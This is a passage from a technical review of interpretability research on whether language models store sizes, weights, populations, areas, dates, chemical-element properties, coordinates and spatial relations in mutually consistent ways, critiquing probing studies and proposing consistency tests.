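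GPT-3's scores on size questions differed by 17 points between two ways of asking the same thing, so a mismatch between a model's stated size and stated weight for an object may come from how the questions are worded. Shu and colleagues also found that these models relied on sizes given in the prompt over what they had learned. When the prompt swapped two objects' sizes, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell to 38% on the yes-or-no questions and 29% on the others. An experiment on stored knowledge therefore has to keep measurements out of the prompt.

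Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with human size rankings in 97% of comparisons between everyday objects, and with measured masses in about 84%. The two figures come from different collections of objects, so they do not prove that GPT-4.1 is more accurate about size than weight. GPT-4.1 is a model from 2025, and these scores are now only of historical interest.

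### Size and weight in recent models

*NewtPhys* (2026) tests 66 models that answer questions about images, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1, and reports that models struggle to estimate an object's density. According to the paper, this is because density requires good estimates of both the volume and the material. This is at best indirect evidence about whether a model's estimates fit together, because a model could answer badly about density and still have consistent estimates of mass and volume.

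*How Deep is Love in LLMs' Hearts?* (2025) describes linear probes that use a model's activations to sort words into big and small, but it describes no probes for weight.

Xu's study comes closest to a joint test. It examines seven vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and produce movements for a robot arm. Most are built on general models that handle both images and text. Xu fitted separate probes for mass, size and ten other properties to the same objects, and used each probe to predict which of two objects has more of the property. Mass probes applied to the object's name in the instruction were right about 69% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. Training on robot data had lowered this accuracy by 8 percentage points from that of the general models. Xu did not check whether the mass estimates agreed with the size estimates, and density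 could not have been calculated from them because the probes only rank objects.

Xu also tested whether the robot models adapt when an object's mass changes but its size doesn't. The tests took place in LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks in which every object has the same density, 100 grams per litre. Weight in this simulation is therefore proportional to size, and a model trained there doesn't need to tell them apart. Xu kept the shape of a milk carton, raised its mass from 32 to 309 grams and changed the instruction to mention a "full carton of milk". Most of the six models in this test lifted the heavier objects just as they had lifted the lighter ones. One model, SmolVLA, lifted more slowly, but it also slowed down when the instruction said "empty carton of milk" or "carton of milk". Two others lifted visibly full mugs and bowls faster than empty ones, whereas people lift heavier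 objects more slowly.

This evidence is about movement, and a model could represent the new weight without using it to control the arm. SmolVLA's reaction to "carton of milk" is still a useful warning that a probe's estimate might also change just because the wording did.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have read the size, weight and density of the same everyday objects from a current language model and checked whether they are consistent. The experiment would not be difficult, because open models are available, the weights and dimensions of many products are public, and linear probes need little computing power. The main challenge would be choosing the objects.

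Sports equipment provides good examples, because the rules of many games fix the size and weight of the ball.

| Object | Volume | Weight | Density | Weight if estimated from size alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling ball | 5.6 litres | 7 kg | 1.3 g/cm³ | 2.8 kg |
| Football (soccer) | 5.6 litres | 430 g | 0.08 g/cm³ | 2.8 kg |
| Golf ball | 41 cm³ | 46 g | 1.1 g/cm³ | 20 g |
| Table tennis ball | 34 cm³ | 2.7 g | 0.08 g/cm³ | 17 g |

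The last column assumes that every object has a density of half a gram per cubic centimetre. A model that estimated weight from size in this way would give the bowling ball and the football the same weight, although the bowling ball is about 16 times as heavy, a difference of 1.2 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. If each weight estimate has an independent error of a factor of 2, or 0.3 on that scale, the difference between two estimates has a typical error of about 0.42. One pair would therefore be suggestive, and 50 pairs would reduce the error of the average difference to about 0.06.

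Other pairs should have equal weights and different sizes. A football weighs about as much as a tin of soup but has more than ten times its volume. These pairs would reveal the opposite error of judging size by weight, which Shi suspected in T5. Thin sheets are best left out because "size" is ambiguous for them.

The probes' training data also needs unusual objects. A weight probe trained only on ordinary objects could do well by reading size instead. It would then fail on the football even if the model had stored the correct weight, and the researcher would wrongly attribute the error to the model. Training on light and heavy objects of every size removes this shortcut. The training set should also exclude both members of a test pair, and preferably all other balls, so that the probe can't simply learn that footballs are light.

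Each quantity should have its own prompt, as in Zhang and colleagues' study, so that ridge regression does not make the estimates agree automatically. The density prompt has to specify the density of the whole object, not of its material. The researcher can calculate the consistency residual for every object, plot the estimated deviations in weight against the true ones, and compare the results with those from static word embeddings. Takagi and colleagues' partial correlations could test whether the weight probe's output also reflects size.

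Asking the model for the three values directly would also help. If its answers are correct for the weights of the bowling ball and the football but the probe gives both the same weight, the information is probably somewhere in the model that the probe doesn't read. If the answers are equally wrong, the model more likely lacks the information.

A second version could change the weight within the text. A full suitcase has the same outer size as an empty one, so the weight and density estimates should be higher for the full suitcase, while the volume estimate should stay the same. The model can't produce this pattern by recalling one stored weight for "suitcase". Following Xu's example, the researcher should also include a phrase such as "blue suitcase", which changes the wording but not the weight.

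## Do the stored numbers of places, people and chemical elements keep their true relations?

Places and famous people are easier to study than everyday objects because public databases list several numbers for each of them. Takagi and colleagues used such data to test whether a model's internal estimates show the same correlations as the real values. They chose five quantities for places (area, elevation, population, latitude and longitude) and three for people (birth year, death year and the year their career started). They tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 32 billion.

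### Applying one quantity's probe to another

For each quantity, Takagi and colleagues fitted PLS probes to 1,000 places or people, using the activation at the end of a question such as "What is the area of Texas?" They then tested the probes on 777 places and 402 people for which the free database Wikidata lists all the quantities. An ordinary test applies the area probe to activations from the area question. In the cross-tests, they applied the area probe to activations from the population question and compared its estimates with the true populations.

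Because area and population correlate at 0.57, a probe that picked up only area would still do fairly well in this cross-test. If its predictions correlated with true area at 0.8 and its errors were unrelated to population, they would correlate with population at 0.8 × 0.57, or about 0.46. A higher correlation means that the probe picks up information about population that area doesn't explain.

The table gives the average strength of the rank correlations, ignoring their sign. For comparison, it includes results for prompts that contain only a name, such as "Texas".

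| Model | Same quantity, question | Same quantity, name only | Other quantity, question | Other quantity, name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

Each probe predicts its own quantity well, and better when that quantity is requested in the prompt. The cross-correlations are much lower on average, but that average combines very different cases. In Wikidata, the average correlation is 0.93 for the three pairs of years for people and 0.18 for the ten pairs of quantities for places. The figures in the table also seem to include pairs that mix people and places, such as a birth-year probe applied to a question about population. No real correlation exists for those pairs. Counting them as zero gives an average of about 0.16 for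 the real data, somewhat below the models' 0.20 to 0.29.

Asking a question also raised the cross-correlations slightly. In the larger Llama, their average rose by almost 0.1, more than the same-quantity average did. This is a little surprising, because if the question led the model to separate the requested quantity from the rest, the area probe should detect less when the question is about population. The rise is only weak evidence that the probes respond to whichever number the question is about, since the differences between individual pairs are much larger.

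### Exaggerated correlations

The internal correlations roughly follow the real ones, including their signs. For example, places at higher latitudes tend to have fewer people, with a correlation of −0.29. If the model stored every quantity on a single scale from "small" to "large", all the internal correlations would be positive, so its representations must contain more than that scale.

However, some of the correlations are too strong. Takagi and colleagues found pairs of quantities whose internal correlation matched or exceeded the real one, even though the probes' errors in measuring each quantity should have weakened it. Among the quantities for places, this affected area, population and latitude. The abstract calls the exaggeration systematic, which is too strong, because the detailed results describe it for only some pairs.

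An exaggerated correlation could arise in at least two ways, with different implications for consistency. The model might not have stored the areas of many places and might estimate them partly from population. Or it might store both quantities accurately but in overlapping directions, so that the area probe picks up population whenever the prompt is about population.

A researcher could test whether the model estimates area from population, or merely represents the two along overlapping directions, by comparing the probe's estimates with the model's answers for places like Macau and Greenland. Macau has about 690,000 people on 33 square kilometres, while Greenland has fewer than 60,000 people on more than 2 million. If the model estimates area from population, its internal estimate of Macau's area will be much too large even when the prompt asks for the area, and it will probably give a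 wrong answer. If the directions merely overlap, the model can still answer correctly, and only the probe's estimate will be wrong.

The name-only prompts help a little, because they contain no question for the probe to respond to. Most of the average cross-correlation remains with these prompts, but much of that average comes from real correlations, so we can't use it to measure how much of the exaggeration remains.

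The results also depend on the choice of probe. PLS probes vary with the layer and the number of directions they keep, and Takagi and colleagues chose the five combinations that best predicted the probe's own quantity. When they instead chose the combinations with the strongest cross-correlations, those correlations were even stronger. This search favours combinations that correlate strongly by chance, so the values are hard to interpret. With probes chosen this way, cross-correlations grew with model size in Llama but not in Qwen, where only the same-quantity correlations grew. It is therefore unclear whether larger models separate linked quantities better.

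### Birth years and career starts

The probe trained on career starts predicted birth years more accurately than the probe trained on birth years. Takagi and colleagues conclude that the model does not clearly separate the two dates.

Most people start their careers in their twenties, so ordering people by career start gives almost the same order as ordering them by birth, and the correlation between the true years is 0.98. A constant error doesn't change rank correlation. For example, Albert Einstein was born in 1879 and started work at the Swiss patent office in 1902. A probe that gave 1902 for his birth year would score no worse if its answers for everyone else were also about 23 years late. Two probes that both track roughly when a person lived would therefore get similar scores, and which of them did better could depend on the 1,000 people used to train each one.

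People with unusual careers would make a better test. Mozart was performing in public at six, while the painter Grandma Moses, born in 1860, took up painting seriously only in her late seventies. If a birth-year probe tracked the start of a career instead, it would be wrong by more than 70 years for her. However, with a correlation of 0.98, such people must be rare in the data.

### Why does population affect the area probe more than the reverse?

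The partial correlations, which hold the other quantity fixed, show that the overlap is uneven. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the population probe mostly tracks population, with a fidelity above 0.7 and a contamination below 0.3. The area probe also picks up a good deal of population, with a fidelity below 0.6 and a contamination above 0.4.

The years show a similar pattern. The birth-year probe reached a fidelity above 0.3, with contamination by career start below 0.2. The career-start probe's fidelity stayed below 0.2, and its contamination by birth year exceeded 0.4. The other models showed similar asymmetries, though contamination was lower in the larger Qwen.

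Takagi and colleagues suggest that models store common facts more strongly than rare ones. Texts about towns probably mention population more often than area, and biographies nearly always give a year of birth. The weaker memory of a town's area would then mix with the stronger memory of its population. This explanation is plausible and fits both pairs, but the team did not count how often the models' training texts mention each quantity. If it is right, the asymmetry should shrink or reverse for places better known for their size than for their population, such as deserts and national parks.

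The result for area and population is more convincing than the one for years, because birth years and career starts correlate too closely for fidelity to be reliable. The pattern recurred in four models, but this is only partly reassuring. All four were tested on the same 402 people with probes trained on the same lists, so any peculiarity of those lists would affect the results for every model.

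### Irrelevant numbers in the prompt

Internal estimates also depend on other numbers in the prompt. In one prompt, Takagi and colleagues gave the model the areas of Anaheim, Saanen, Yazd and Gdynia, all between 120 and 135 square kilometres, then asked for the area of Sapporo, which is about 1,120. They varied the number of examples and asked 1,000 questions for each of six quantities. To measure the effect, they correlated the model's answer with the average of the example answers while holding the true answer fixed.

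All four models shifted their answers towards the values in the examples. The effect grew with the number of examples and was larger in the smaller models. Changing the layout or order of the examples made no systematic difference, but using examples with a wider range of values weakened the effect slightly.

The shift isn't necessarily a fault. The area of Gdynia has no bearing on the area of Sapporo, but four similar areas in a row may suggest that the questioner is listing places of similar size. A person who did not know the area of Sapporo might also guess something close to 130.

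Takagi and colleagues put eight examples in each prompt and read the models' internal estimate of the requested quantity at the final question mark. These estimates also shifted towards the examples. In the Llama models, the shift was strongest around the 20th layer and then declined. In the Qwen models, it fell at first, rose more slowly and had a second peak in the late layers.

The internal estimates correlated less with the models' answers than with the examples, and this gap was wider in the larger models, so the examples can shift a large model's internal estimate without shifting its answer as much. Takagi and colleagues think larger models recall the fact through a more complex process that a linear probe misses. A simpler possibility is that the answer doesn't depend much on the direction the probe reads. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) examines this problem with birth-year probes in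 Llama 2 and argues that probes fitted without regularisation, such as the ridge penalty, favour features that do not work for interventions.

If examples of areas shift a model's area estimate but not its population estimate, the two may fail a consistency check even though the model's stored facts have not changed. Takagi and colleagues used examples of the same quantity as the question, so it is unclear whether a list of areas would also shift an estimate of population.

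### What rank correlations leave out

Takagi and colleagues did not test any exact relation. With rank correlation, a model could place every career start before the person's birth and still score perfectly on both dates. The study therefore shows whether the estimates have roughly the right correlations across many places or people, but not whether the numbers for one place or person can all be true together.

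Takagi and colleagues hypothesized that models store numerical quantities in shared directions. The cross-tests support some overlap, as does Heinzerling and Inui's finding that changing one quantity inside a model also affects others. But Takagi and colleagues did not find a single set of directions that represents every kind of number.

### The periodic table as a spiral

The quantities that describe a chemical element are linked more strictly than those that describe a town. An element's atomic number is the number of protons in its nucleus, and it determines the element's place in the periodic table, where rows are called periods and columns are called groups. Elements in the same group, such as sodium and potassium, have similar chemical properties.

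In *Do Llamas understand the periodic table?*, Lei and Cooper (2025) examined how Llama models represent the first 50 elements. They left out the heavier ones because the smallest model sometimes got facts about them wrong. They mainly asked whether the activations for the elements follow a particular shape, such as a line or a spiral. In the spiral, the atomic number gives the height, and the angle makes a full turn every 18 elements, the number of groups in the periodic table. Elements with similar chemistry therefore lie in the same direction from the centre, at different heights.

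They tested each shape in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by leaving out one element at a time. For sodium, the procedure would be:

1. Reduce the activations for the other 49 elements to 30 directions and fit a linear map from these to the elements' positions on the spiral.
2. Run the map in reverse to calculate the activation that sodium should have, given its position on the spiral.
3. Give the model the text "In the periodic table, the atomic number of element" and replace the activation at the last word with the calculated one, at layer 20.
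4. See which number the model produces.

The model never sees the word "sodium", but it should answer 11 if the spiral matches its own arrangement of the elements.

With the spiral, about 70% of the answers were within 2 of the correct atomic number. The figure was 38% for a straight line ordered by atomic number and 20% for a spiral with shuffled angles. Shuffling the atomic numbers on the line reduced the line's figure to 10%, about what random guessing between 1 and 50 would give. The spiral worked less well for numbers outside chemistry, so the pattern does not come only from how the model represents counting.

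The spiral produced more answers that were nearly right, but the straight line had a higher R² than any spiral, at 0.89 compared with 0.82 for the best one. The spiral's misses must therefore have been larger.

Lei and Cooper also supplied the atomic number themselves, as part of sodium's position, so the model did not have to work it out from the group and the period. The experiment shows that the activations of the other elements are regular enough to predict roughly where the missing element's activations belong, and that the model's later layers can turn this prediction into a number. This is more than a correlation between probe outputs, but it does not test whether the model's values for atomic number, group and period agree.

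### Links that weaken in later layers

Lei and Cooper also tested whether an activation contains properties other than the one requested in the prompt. They trained probes for a property, such as an element's group, on activations from three sources: prompts requesting that property, prompts requesting a different one, and the element's name before any property appeared in the prompt.

About halfway through the models, the probes did better on prompts about a different property than on the name alone, so asking for one property seems to make related ones easier to decode too. From about 60% of the way through, the probes did worst on prompts about a different property. The advantage of asking for the right property then kept growing, with a significant trend in 14 of 15 combinations of model and property. The comparison with the name alone is not quite fair, because those activations come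 from an earlier token, when the model has processed less text.

Lei and Cooper tested the links more directly by predicting the activation for one property from the activation for another. For magnesium, this would mean predicting the activation for its group from the activation for its atomic number. They reduced the activations to 20 directions, fitted a linear map and scored it on elements left out of the fitting. R² was high in the early layers, probably because the prompts were worded almost identically. It peaked again in the middle layers and then declined. They conclude that the middle layers connect related properties and the later layers specialise in the one requested.

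However, both activations also encode that the element is magnesium. A linear map could use this shared identity without capturing any relation between atomic number and group. A good control would be to predict the activation for an unrelated fact, such as the number of letters in the element's name. If that worked equally well, the result would reflect only the shared identity, but if predictions were much better for related properties, that would be stronger evidence for a link between them.

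The links are strongest in the middle layers, but the last layers are more precise. Probes identified an element's exact period about 70% of the time in the middle layers and almost always in the last ones. For the group, accuracy rose from about 60% to almost 100%. Most mistakes in the middle layers were close to the correct value.

This would complicate an exact check, which the periodic table otherwise makes easy. Elements 3 to 10 are in period 2, and elements 11 to 18 are in period 3. If the internal estimate of sodium's atomic number were 9 instead of 11, it would imply period 2, contradicting a correct estimate of period 3. Many of the first 50 elements lie within two places of a boundary between periods, so even small errors would cause contradictions. Lei and Cooper had probes for both quantities but scored them separately. Checking them together in every layer would show whether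 the contradictions disappear as the estimates become more precise.

### Knowledge of a relation or shared storage?

Neither study shows that a model uses the relation between two quantities. Exaggerated correlations could come from overlapping directions, and the linear maps between chemical properties could work because both activations identify the same element. The spiral is harder to dismiss because it reflects both the order of the elements and their chemical similarity.

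Even so, *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) argues that regularities in how often words appear together determine the shapes found in both word embeddings and transformers. For example, it proposes that how often two months are mentioned together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, so a model that learns these frequencies will arrange the months in a circle. The shapes persist even after substantial changes to the frequencies, because many other words carry the same pattern.

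*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) lists months, years and geographic coordinates among the cases covered by the word-statistics account. The account might well extend to elements, since texts about sodium probably mention potassium more often than most other metals. The spiral would then reflect real chemistry, because chemistry shapes what people write, but the model would not need a rule connecting atomic number to group. The same paper points out that such accounts explain a fixed arrangement, but not how it changes from layer to layer. Word statistics alone therefore do not explain the weakening in the later layers.

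Population density would be a good test of whether a model preserves the relation between quantities or merely stores them in shared directions. Density equals population divided by area, so for a given population, a larger area means a lower density. Directions that merely mixed the three quantities would tend to raise all three estimates together. Macau, for example, has about 21,000 people per square kilometre. If its population affected the area estimate and made it ten times too large, the population and area estimates would imply a density of only 2,100. A correct density estimate would be ten times higher, giving a consistency residual of 1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. An error of that size would be easy to detect if it recurred across many small, crowded places.

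## Do positions, distances and directions form one consistent space?

Positions, distances and directions constrain one another more tightly than areas and populations do. On a flat map, 100 towns have 200 coordinates, which determine all 4,950 distances and every direction between them. With four towns, the distances alone are enough for an exact check. Suppose A is 4 km from B and 3 km from D, C is 3 km from B and 4 km from D, and A and C are 5 km apart. On flat ground, B and D must then be either 5 km or 1.4 km apart.

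Directions must also be consistent, so if Lyon is north of Marseille, Marseille must be south of Lyon. Distances and directions constrain each other too. If a house is 3 km east of a station and the station is 4 km north of a church, the house must be 5 km from the church. A model could easily contradict itself if it stored each of these statements separately, but not if it stored one position per place and calculated distances and directions from those positions.

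This strictness is of little use if a researcher fits only a coordinate probe, because distances calculated from any set of coordinates are consistent with each other, even if the coordinates are random. Detecting an inconsistency requires a second estimate, such as a distance read from a prompt that names both towns. Most research on places estimates only coordinates, so it mainly shows how accurate they are and what kind of knowledge could have produced them.

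### A map of the world in Llama 2

The claim that language models contain a map comes mainly from Gurnee and Tegmark. They collected the names and coordinates of 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. They ran each name through Llama 2 and fitted ridge probes for latitude and longitude. These probes reached an R² of 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out places, and a small neural network did only slightly better, reaching at most 0.93. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made little difference, so the information seems to be present even when the model isn't asked for it.

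Scores were lower for smaller areas. Probes trained on places in the United States scored 0.80 to 0.86, while those trained on places in New York City scored only 0.22 to 0.36. Many of the New York places were obscure, such as individual schools, churches and housing projects.

Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that a good map could be misleading. Suppose the activations contained only a yes-or-no feature for each country. The probe could learn France's average latitude and longitude from its training data and assign them to every place with the "in France" feature. Those places would all land in the middle of France, and the world map would look about right, but the geometry would come from the probe rather than the model. The same features would fit a map with France and Peru swapped just as well.

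To test this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training data and predicted the locations of the places in it. For each place, they measured the share of all places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Random guessing gives an error of about 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the place's country was left out. The probe put the missing countries in roughly the right direction from the average of the training places, but not in the right position. A distance calculated from these positions could therefore be badly wrong even where the direction is right.

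Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features. They note that a hierarchy of regions could also explain the result, since a feature for "Scandinavia" would put Norway near Sweden without any coordinates. In New York, leaving out a borough raised the largest model's error from 0.26 to 0.43, not much better than guessing.

Marcus objected in *muddles about models* that correlations with space are not a causal model of it. Gurnee and Tegmark had a partial answer, because they had found individual neurons in Llama 2 whose activity follows location. Setting one of these neurons to zero worsened the model's predictions most in descriptions of climate. Setting another to zero worsened them most in phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in", where the next word was "Europe". The model therefore uses these neurons, but naming a climate or a continent requires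 only a rough idea of the region.

### From an atlas to a globe

Latitude and longitude are awkward for calculating distances because longitude jumps from 180° to −180° in the mid-Pacific. Fiji is at about 178° east and Samoa at 172° west. They are about 1,100 km apart, but subtracting their longitudes gives a difference of 350°.

jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, avoided the jump by fitting probes to positions in three dimensions. On a globe of radius 1, a place with latitude φ and longitude θ has the coordinates

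x = cos φ cos θ, y = cos φ sin θ, z = sin φ

The post used Gurnee and Tegmark's set of places and activations from 70% of the way through the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The predicted positions of held-out places were off by an average of 535 miles (about 860 km), measured in a straight line through the Earth. This is roughly the distance from Paris to Berlin.

Globe coordinates also allow a consistency check that flat map coordinates don't. Every point on the surface satisfies x² + y² + z² = 1, and because this rule is not linear, fitting three linear probes does not enforce it. Estimates that break the rule describe a point off the surface. For example, a model that could not tell whether "Birmingham" meant the city in England or the one in Alabama might produce estimates halfway between the two, almost 900 km underground. The post reports the average error but not how far the predictions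 lay from the surface. Ridge probes pull predictions towards the average, which would normally put them somewhat below the surface.

The objection about countries still applies to the globe, because a probe can assign each country a point on a globe as easily as a point on a flat map. jacob_drori also tested only places whose country the model named correctly, which excluded about 7,000 of the 40,000. One commenter suspected that much simpler models would give a similar result, since nearby places tend to appear together in text.

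### How much comes from knowing the country?

Barenholtz tested that suspicion. Averaging the static embeddings of the words in a name gives the two Birminghams the same vector. He therefore added vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own static vector, so each Birmingham has a separate one. Training adjusts an article's vector to predict the words around links to it and the articles connected to it.

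The table compares these vectors with two language models on the same 5,984 held-out places. Each pair of numbers gives latitude first, then longitude.

| Source of the estimates | R² | Median error | Correlation within countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static embeddings of the words in the name (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Static vector of the Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 |
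| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 |

By R², the article vectors match Pythia and come within 0.11 of Llama 2. The language models have a much clearer advantage in typical error. Llama 2's median error is 758 km, less than a third of the article vectors' median error. The comparison also favors the article vectors in two ways. Each vector is already matched to the right place, whereas Llama 2 has to identify the place from its name, and the vectors were trained on Wikipedia, which is also the source of the places.

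For the last column, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true coordinates, then correlated what was left. Llama 2's correlations were 0.36 for latitude and 0.24 for longitude, so its predictions account for only about 13% and 6% of the variation within countries.

A high R² for the whole world can hide this because most of the variation is between countries. Barenholtz calculated that assigning every place the average coordinates of its country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. A model that represented each place's country and nothing else about its position could therefore outscore Llama 2.

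He also looked for words that could carry the signal. Eastern places had embeddings closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western places to "Purdue" and "UCLA". None of these words is a coordinate. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* extends its explanation for the circle of months to latitude and longitude, with the distance between two places replacing the time between two months.

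In Barenholtz's hardest test, probes had to predict coordinates on a continent left out of their training. Both the static vectors and the language models did worse than a constant guess, and the R² over all five continents was −0.22 for Llama 2's latitudes and −0.64 for its longitudes. This test may be too hard to be very informative. Few places outside the Americas share their longitudes, so a probe trained without the Americas has to extrapolate, and Llama 2's median longitude error there was 152°. Asia shares its latitudes with other continents, and Llama 2's median latitude error there was 6.5°, compared with 12° for GloVe.

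Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack a map. The largest model he tested has 7 billion parameters, and he did not examine whether the models use the information that probes read. Llama 2's advantage might come from richer word associations or a different kind of representation, and he says his comparisons can't fully separate the two. He recommends testing places whose locations differ from what their names and neighbours suggest.

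### What the map implies for neighbouring towns

If Llama 2's position errors are independent and equally large in every direction, a median error of 758 km implies a typical error of about 900 km in the distance between two places. That is 9% of the roughly 9,700 km between Paris and Tokyo. Dijon and Beaune, in Burgundy, are only 37 km apart, so the same error would make the estimated distance useless and the direction close to random.

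Errors that neighbouring towns share would cancel when the distance between them is calculated, but if the probe put every French town at the centre of France, all distances within France would be zero. Barenholtz's figures suggest that the probe instead spreads each country's places too widely. When he replaced each of Llama 2's predictions with the average prediction for its country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, so the differences that the probe finds within countries make its predictions less accurate overall. These figures imply that the predictions for a country's places are spread about one and a half times as widely as the places themselves. Towns in the same district may still share much of their error, but nobody seems to have measured this.

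The low correlations within countries are partly due to the probe, which mainly learns to tell countries apart because it minimises squared errors across the whole world. Barenholtz removed everything from the activations that could be linearly predicted from a place's country and fitted a new probe to the rest. The R² for the world fell to about 0.01, as expected, but the correlation within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. Llama 2 evidently contains more local geography than a world probe recovers.

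A fair test of neighbouring towns therefore needs a probe trained on their region. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for the United States are encouraging, with an R² of 0.80 for the same 7-billion-parameter model. However, much of that R² could come from information about which state a place is in, just as much of the worldwide R² comes from information about the country.

Evidence from within cities is weaker. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three open models the coordinates of Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London and had them describe the locations. Before any extra training, two of the models did worse than descriptions picked at random from other listings. They also grouped the locations by the similarity of their activations, and these groups were scattered almost at random on a map of the city. But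 recognising a neighbourhood from its coordinates is different from, and probably harder than, locating a named place. A model could represent Venice Beach as west of Hollywood without being able to identify either from its coordinates.

Towns near a border would serve the same purpose here as the beach ball. Strasbourg, in France, is only a few kilometres from Kehl, in Germany, but about 900 km from Brest, at the other end of France. A model that located places mainly by country would put Strasbourg too close to Brest and too far from Kehl. Researchers could test direction with Windsor, in Canada, which is south of Detroit although most of Canada is north of the United States. They could read the distance and direction from prompts that name both towns, then check whether these match the coordinates read from each name alone.

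### Are left and right opposites inside a model?

A model may have memorised where real places are. To avoid this problem, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) used invented layouts in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, describing them in sentences such as "The cup is above the table." They used 61 household object names and six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind. Most of their results come from a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2.

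They define a spatial world model as a set of objects, each with a position in three-dimensional space. For a model's activations to qualify, "left", "above" and "in front" must correspond to three directions at right angles to one another. The opposite of each relation must be the same direction reversed, and combinations must add up:

right = −left

above-left ≈ above + left

The definition leaves out distances, so the study tests only whether directions are consistent.

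Linear probes identified the relation in a sentence with 100% accuracy, but they only had to detect which relation word, such as "above" or "left", the sentence contained. The angles between the probes' directions are more informative. Tehenan and colleagues measured them in the full activations and again after using PCA to reduce the directions to three dimensions. The table gives the results for layer 24 and the success rates of an intervention described below.

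| Pair | Angle from exact opposites, full activations | Angle after PCA | Success of the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above / below | 63° | 12° | 100% / 100% |
| Left / right | 15° | 5° | 100% / 79% |
| In front / behind | 84° | 6° | 62% / 5% |

These angles are presumably measured between one direction and the reverse of its opposite, so 0° would mean exact opposites and 90° would mean no relation. The paper reports them with positive similarities, which would normally mean that the two directions point the same way, but its text and plots put them on opposite sides.

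In the full activations, only left and right come close to being opposites. PCA makes all three pairs look almost exactly opposite, but it can do this by discarding whatever the two members of a pair have in common. Suppose "left" is (−1, 1) and "right" is (1, 1), where the second number marks both as horizontal. These directions are at right angles. If PCA drops the second number, −1 and 1 remain, which are exact opposites. The shared part isn't necessarily a flaw, since left and right do have something in common that above lacks. The angles after PCA show that the members of each pair are opposites in some part of the activations, which is a weaker claim than that the model represents them as opposites.

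The results for combinations follow the same pattern. Tehenan and colleagues added the average activations for "above" and "right" and compared the sum with the average for "diagonally above and right". For the four diagonals made from above, below, left and right, the angle between the sum and the combined phrase averaged 67° in the full activations and 6° after PCA. For all twelve combinations across three dimensions, the averages were about 70° and 20°. An angle of 20° is far better than chance, but simply mixing the words would also produce a small angle, because the combined phrase contains both "above" and "right". It would help to know whether the sum for "above" and "right" is closer to that phrase than to "diagonally above and left".

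The positions of objects give slightly better evidence of consistency. After PCA, the activations for the first object in a sentence formed clusters that matched its stated position with a purity of 77.5%. The second object's positions roughly mirrored the first's, as they must if one object is above the other. But even this pattern could come from the relation word alone. A stricter test would be to describe the same layout with opposite relation words, such as "The cup is above the table" and "The table is below the cup", and check whether the cup's represented position is the same in both.

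To test whether the model uses these directions, Tehenan and colleagues added the direction for one relation to the activation at the last token, just before the model answered, and asked where the object was. The answer matched the added direction in 446 of 600 trials (74%), but in only 5 of 100 for "behind". They suggest that "in front of" is hard to isolate because it spans several tokens. That doesn't explain why "behind", a single word, did much worse than "in front of", or why "to the left of", which also spans several tokens, worked every time. The angles in the full activations fit these results better, since the directions for "in front of" and "behind" were the furthest from being opposites.

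The successes are also ambiguous, because adding the direction for "left" might move the object in the model's internal layout or only make the word "left" more likely. Asking where the plate is relative to the cup would distinguish the two explanations. If the cup has moved to the left of the plate in the internal layout, the model should also answer that the plate is to the right of the cup.

### One map or many separate links?

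A model could answer questions about a layout by storing the position of each object, or by storing links such as "the cup is above the table" and "the book is left of the cup" separately and combining them only when a question requires it. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) tested these two possibilities in 11 open models. They used family ties, age orderings and similar links rather than spatial relations, but the experiment would work for space too.

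In one prompt, Alice has a daughter, Beth, and Beth has a daughter, Carol, so Carol is Alice's granddaughter. In a second prompt, only the first link is different. Beth is Alice's mother, so Carol is Alice's sister. Qin and colleagues ran models on the first prompt but replaced the activations for the link between Beth and Carol with those from the second prompt. This should change the answer to "sister" if the activations encode Carol's position in the whole family, but have no effect if they encode only her link to Beth. The answer mostly remained "granddaughter", so the models seem to store separate links. In some cases, especially with family trees, the answers shifted towards "sister", so the models may also use positions.

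If a model stores a relation and its inverse separately, the two can contradict each other. Qin and colleagues edited a small part of what a model had stored about Alice, and it then answered that Alice's daughter was Beth but that Beth's mother was Daisy. If models store spatial relations in the same way, their answers about "above" and "below" could also be inconsistent.

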